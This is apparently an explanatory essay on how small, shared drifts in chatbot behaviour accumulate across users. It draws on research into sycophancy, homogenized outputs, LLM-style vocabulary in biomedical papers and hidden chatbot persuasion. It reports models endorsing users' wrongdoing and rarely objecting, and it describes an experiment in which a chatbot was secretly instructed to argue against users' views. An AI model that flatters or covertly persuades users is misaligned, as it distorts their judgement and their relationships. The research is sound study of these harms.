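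| Number of answers | Typical total of the random errors | Total of the shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 billion | 32,000 | 20 million |

The drift is too small to distinguish from the noise in up to 2,500 answers, but over a billion answers it is more than 600 times as large as the noise.

These totals matter only where something pools the answers, as an election pools votes or a scientific field pools results. If each person acts on their own answer, random errors don't cancel, because an overly alarming answer to one patient doesn't help another who got an overly reassuring one. Suppose the harm to each person grows with the square of the error, so that doubling the error quadruples the harm. The drift then raises the average harm from 1 to 1 + 0.02² = 1.0004, an increase of only 0.04%, even though it dominates the pooled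 total.

Squared harm is only one possibility. If each extra bit of flattery does the same damage whatever the answer was like before, the drift does 0.02 of harm to each user, and the total grows in proportion to the number of users. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on what the drift does to people, and the most direct evidence is about flattery.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

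In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond when people describe their own behaviour, and how the responses affect those people. They tested 11 models, including the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an everyday level of flattery rather than that of the update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

The prompts came from three collections. The first had 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they are in the wrong, and in every case the community had decided that they were. The third had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the quarrels and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

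The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, is a difference in percentage points. An earlier version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title gives the counts for the advice requests. Among replies that took a clear side, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged 87%, a gap of 48 percentage points. In relative terms, the models endorsed users 2.2 times as often. The 49 appears to be the average of the gaps for the three collections, which were 48, 51 and 47 points. The human rate for the quarrels was zero by design, because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts that the community had condemned.

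Most replies took no clear side, and the 39% and 87% exclude them. Counting every reply to the advice requests gives different results.

| Reply to the user's action | Humans | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed it | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly objected to it | 19% | 3% |
| Did neither | 69% | 72% |

The models endorsed people about twice as often as humans did and, more strikingly, hardly ever objected. This kind of sycophancy is easy to overlook because an overseer who reads one polite, practical answer has no reason to think an objection is missing.

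Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

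| | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in feeling in the right | +1.53 to +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Change in willingness to make amends | −1.03 to −1.45 points | −0.49 points |

In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

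These are large effects for a single exchange, but the experiments compared two extremes. The critical chatbot in the live study was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap may come from its severity rather than the other chatbot's flattery. The study had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and some participants who felt less sorry then may have apologised later.

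A drift would be much smaller than the gap between those extremes. Suppose an update turns one reply in ten from critical to supportive, and the effects shrink in proportion. Average willingness to make amends in real conflicts would fall by 0.05 points, which no user would notice. The share of people who admit fault would fall by 2.5 percentage points, or 25,000 fewer admissions in a million conversations about quarrels. This is a rough extrapolation from imagined cases in which the user was in the wrong. In real quarrels the user is sometimes right, so some of the missing admissions would do no harm.

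Even so, these effects would not cancel across users. If two flatmates fall out and each consults a flattering chatbot, each becomes surer of being right and less willing to apologise. A survey of average opinion about who was right would miss this harm, because their opinions move in opposite directions and the average stays the same.

### Why users' ratings can reinforce the harm

Users are best placed to report flattery, but participants preferred the supportive replies. They rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return for similar questions, by 13% in the live study. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more. If a developer trains on ratings like these, agreeable answers earn more reward than critical ones, so by the covariance rule training makes them more common.

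Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an unusually sycophantic chatbot less useful than an ordinary one, which seems to contradict this. But their ordinary chatbot was already somewhat flattering, while the alternative in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was a critic. Both results fit the earlier suggestion that people like flattery only up to a point. Ratings would then push a model to that point and keep it there. The drift would stop growing, but at a level that still does harm.

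It is also unclear whether agreement makes people surer of themselves on every subject. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers had an AI system try to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. Attempts to weaken those views lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect. People may have already heard the arguments for their own politics many times, whereas a chatbot may be the first to give an opinion on their recent quarrel with a sister. If so, flattery does most of its harm when people ask about personal matters.

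### Similar answers from different models

Homogenization, the loss of variety across outputs, can do harm even when every answer is good. If a thousand pupils ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time and 800 of them get a river, each pupil has a serviceable metaphor, and only the teacher who reads them all notices the lack of variety. Splitting each output's score into true value and reward error can't capture this loss, because it is a property of the whole collection.

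In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this on a large scale. They collected 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers, such as requests for a slogan or a story idea. For 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 answers from each model. They compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores two texts close to 1 if they are alike. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even with settings that encourage variety.

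Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarity between pairs ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data, or training on other models' output, may be the cause, but they couldn't test either explanation.

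Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures are less alarming than they look. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. Using Jiang and colleagues' own data, they picked out pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in a run with a sampling method meant to add variety. So the answers are more alike than the shared request alone explains, but a good deal of the similarity the original paper measured comes from the answers being about the same thing.

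Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. A river appeared in about 80% of the models' answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody had measured how often they do it now. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the models have narrowed the range of metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A clean baseline for human writing therefore has to come from before these models were in use.

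The sameness may be fairly easy to reduce. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor in the voice of a poet known for startling imagery, or told the model to avoid what most models would say. With either prompt, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

### Second opinions that share an error

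Similarity between models has a more practical consequence for anyone who asks several chatbots the same question to be safe. If n advisers have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.25, five chatbots are worth 2.5 independent advisers and a hundred are worth 3.9. However many the user adds, they never exceed 1/r, which is four. With r = 0, all hundred would count.

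This formula connects the two columns of the earlier table. A drift that every model shares acts like a common error, and consulting more models doesn't remove it. We can't estimate r from the similarity scores, though, because similar wording doesn't show whether two answers err in the same direction. The sycophancy tests are more informative. On the advice requests, all 11 models, from seven developers, leaned the same way, with endorsement rates between 77 and 94%. A user who asks a second chatbot about a quarrel will probably be told again that they were right.

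### A change of style in scientific papers

The clearest case of small shifts adding up across a whole population is in scientific writing. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It compared how often words appeared in a given year with the frequency predicted from earlier years. The method comes from studies of the Covid pandemic, which estimated excess deaths in the same way.

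In an earlier version of the paper, Kobak and colleagues (2024) extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and looked for words that had risen well above it. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that language models had processed at least 4.5% of all abstracts. They raised this minimum by combining many such words. The published estimate is at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

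The pandemic had also changed the vocabulary of biomedicine, but with words for new subjects, such as "remdesivir". The words that became more common in 2024 were almost all stylistic, mostly verbs and adjectives. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) extends this kind of analysis from abstracts to the full texts of open-access papers and finds an excess of these words in 89% of them by the end of 2025. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because words that models overuse have many more chances to appear in a full paper. Some authors may also have picked up the words from reading each other.

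No reader would object to one "crucial" in an abstract, but within three years the vocabulary of a large part of a scientific literature had shifted in the same direction. This is diffuse drift, but the word counts don't show whether it did harm, because they don't measure whether papers became less accurate or their ideas less varied. Kobak and colleagues worry that introductions on a given topic will come to contain the same ideas and cite the same references, which would be a real loss. They also note that models help researchers write in a second language. If a clear paper with a few overused adjectives replaces a confusing one, the change is an improvement despite the drift in style. Researchers could check for a loss of variety by counting distinct hypotheses or cited works over the same years.

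### Eight weeks of small pushes

Researchers have measured the harm from flattery in a single conversation, but can only guess at the total over many. A field experiment on political persuasion measured the total effect directly and found very little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the service, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

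Three groups used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's existing opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
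|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

In an experiment designed to make small hidden pushes accumulate, short weekly surveys showed no sign of the hidden effect growing. This is the best evidence against the assumption that such pushes must accumulate.

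The main reason seems to be that few of the pushes happened. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden group had been in a conversation that mentioned a basic income, although they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. If the whole effect fell on the 60% who did, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

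The arguments were also brief, since the chatbot was supposed to mention the policy in passing, and this may matter a great deal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds, largely by producing more information more quickly. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A passing remark lacks that advantage. This would also help explain why, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the strong effects in studies haven't shown up in the world, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology.

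Training drift can affect users more often than this kind of persuasion. A chatbot with a hidden opinion about one policy can influence users only when that subject comes up, while a chatbot that tends to take the user's side can do so whenever people talk about themselves. It also does this in the main answer to a question the user cares about. Velez and colleagues' result therefore applies more to drift on rare topics than to sycophancy.

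The total effect also depends on the direction of the shifts. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy towards each other, and much of the effect on a vote would have cancelled out. A company that wanted to influence an election would push everyone the same way. A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million voters would then be a million votes, enough to decide a close election. However, the experiment can't rule out that the true shift was zero.

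### How quickly an effect wears off

Whether repeated pushes build up also depends on how long each one lasts. If every week adds a shift of s and a fraction f of the accumulated shift wears off before the next, the total doesn't grow forever. It levels off at

s / f

because at that point a week's fading exactly offsets a week's push. If half the effect disappears each week, the total never exceeds twice a single push. If nothing disappears, f is zero and there is no limit.

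Velez and colleagues provide a rough value for f. Before the main experiment, they paid their participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it more favourably to some than to others. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, it lost about 16% of what remained each week. Weekly conversations that each had the same initial effect would then add up to 4.8 times the effect of one conversation after eight weeks, and never more than about 6.4 times. We can't tell from two measurements whether the rate was constant, and people may also stop responding to an argument they have heard before. But an effect that lasts this long could build up under weekly exposure, so the hidden arguments probably failed because they came too rarely, not because people forgot them at once.

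Correction can make shifts in belief fade faster. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. This is encouraging for false factual claims, which somebody can correct by pointing to the facts.

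Flattery is harder to correct than a factual error, because no fact shows that a chatbot should have mentioned the other side of a quarrel. The users who most need to hear that side now feel sure they were right. Warning labels may not help either. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much. Correction is most likely to come from the other person in the quarrel, who may say that they expect an apology. Someone who increasingly takes quarrels to a chatbot instead of to friends will hear fewer of these objections.

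### When small harms accumulate

Small shifts are most likely to add up to a large harm when they push many people in the same harmful direction, recur before the last effect has worn off, and go uncorrected. Everyday sycophancy comes closest to meeting these conditions, because models from different companies share it, people often ask for personal advice, and their ratings tend to reward it. Changes in the vocabulary of scientific papers are widespread and share a direction, but they have not been shown to cause harm. Hidden arguments about a basic income were not frequent enough and did not push the population in a common direction. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would meet all the conditions if competition did push every company and state the same way.

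A developer can change some of these conditions without knowing how harmful a drift is. Restoring an earlier model, as happened after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, stops new exposures for everyone at once, and any effect that has built up can then start to fade. Using several reward models would help if their faults were independent, but the sycophancy results suggest that faults in different companies' models often aren't.

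The total harm from sycophancy is still unknown because Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of one strong dose, while ordinary users get weak doses repeatedly. Velez and colleagues' design would suit this question well. Researchers could give a few thousand people a slightly more or slightly less agreeable assistant for some months, then ask their friends and partners, who had never talked to it, how quarrels with the participants had gone.
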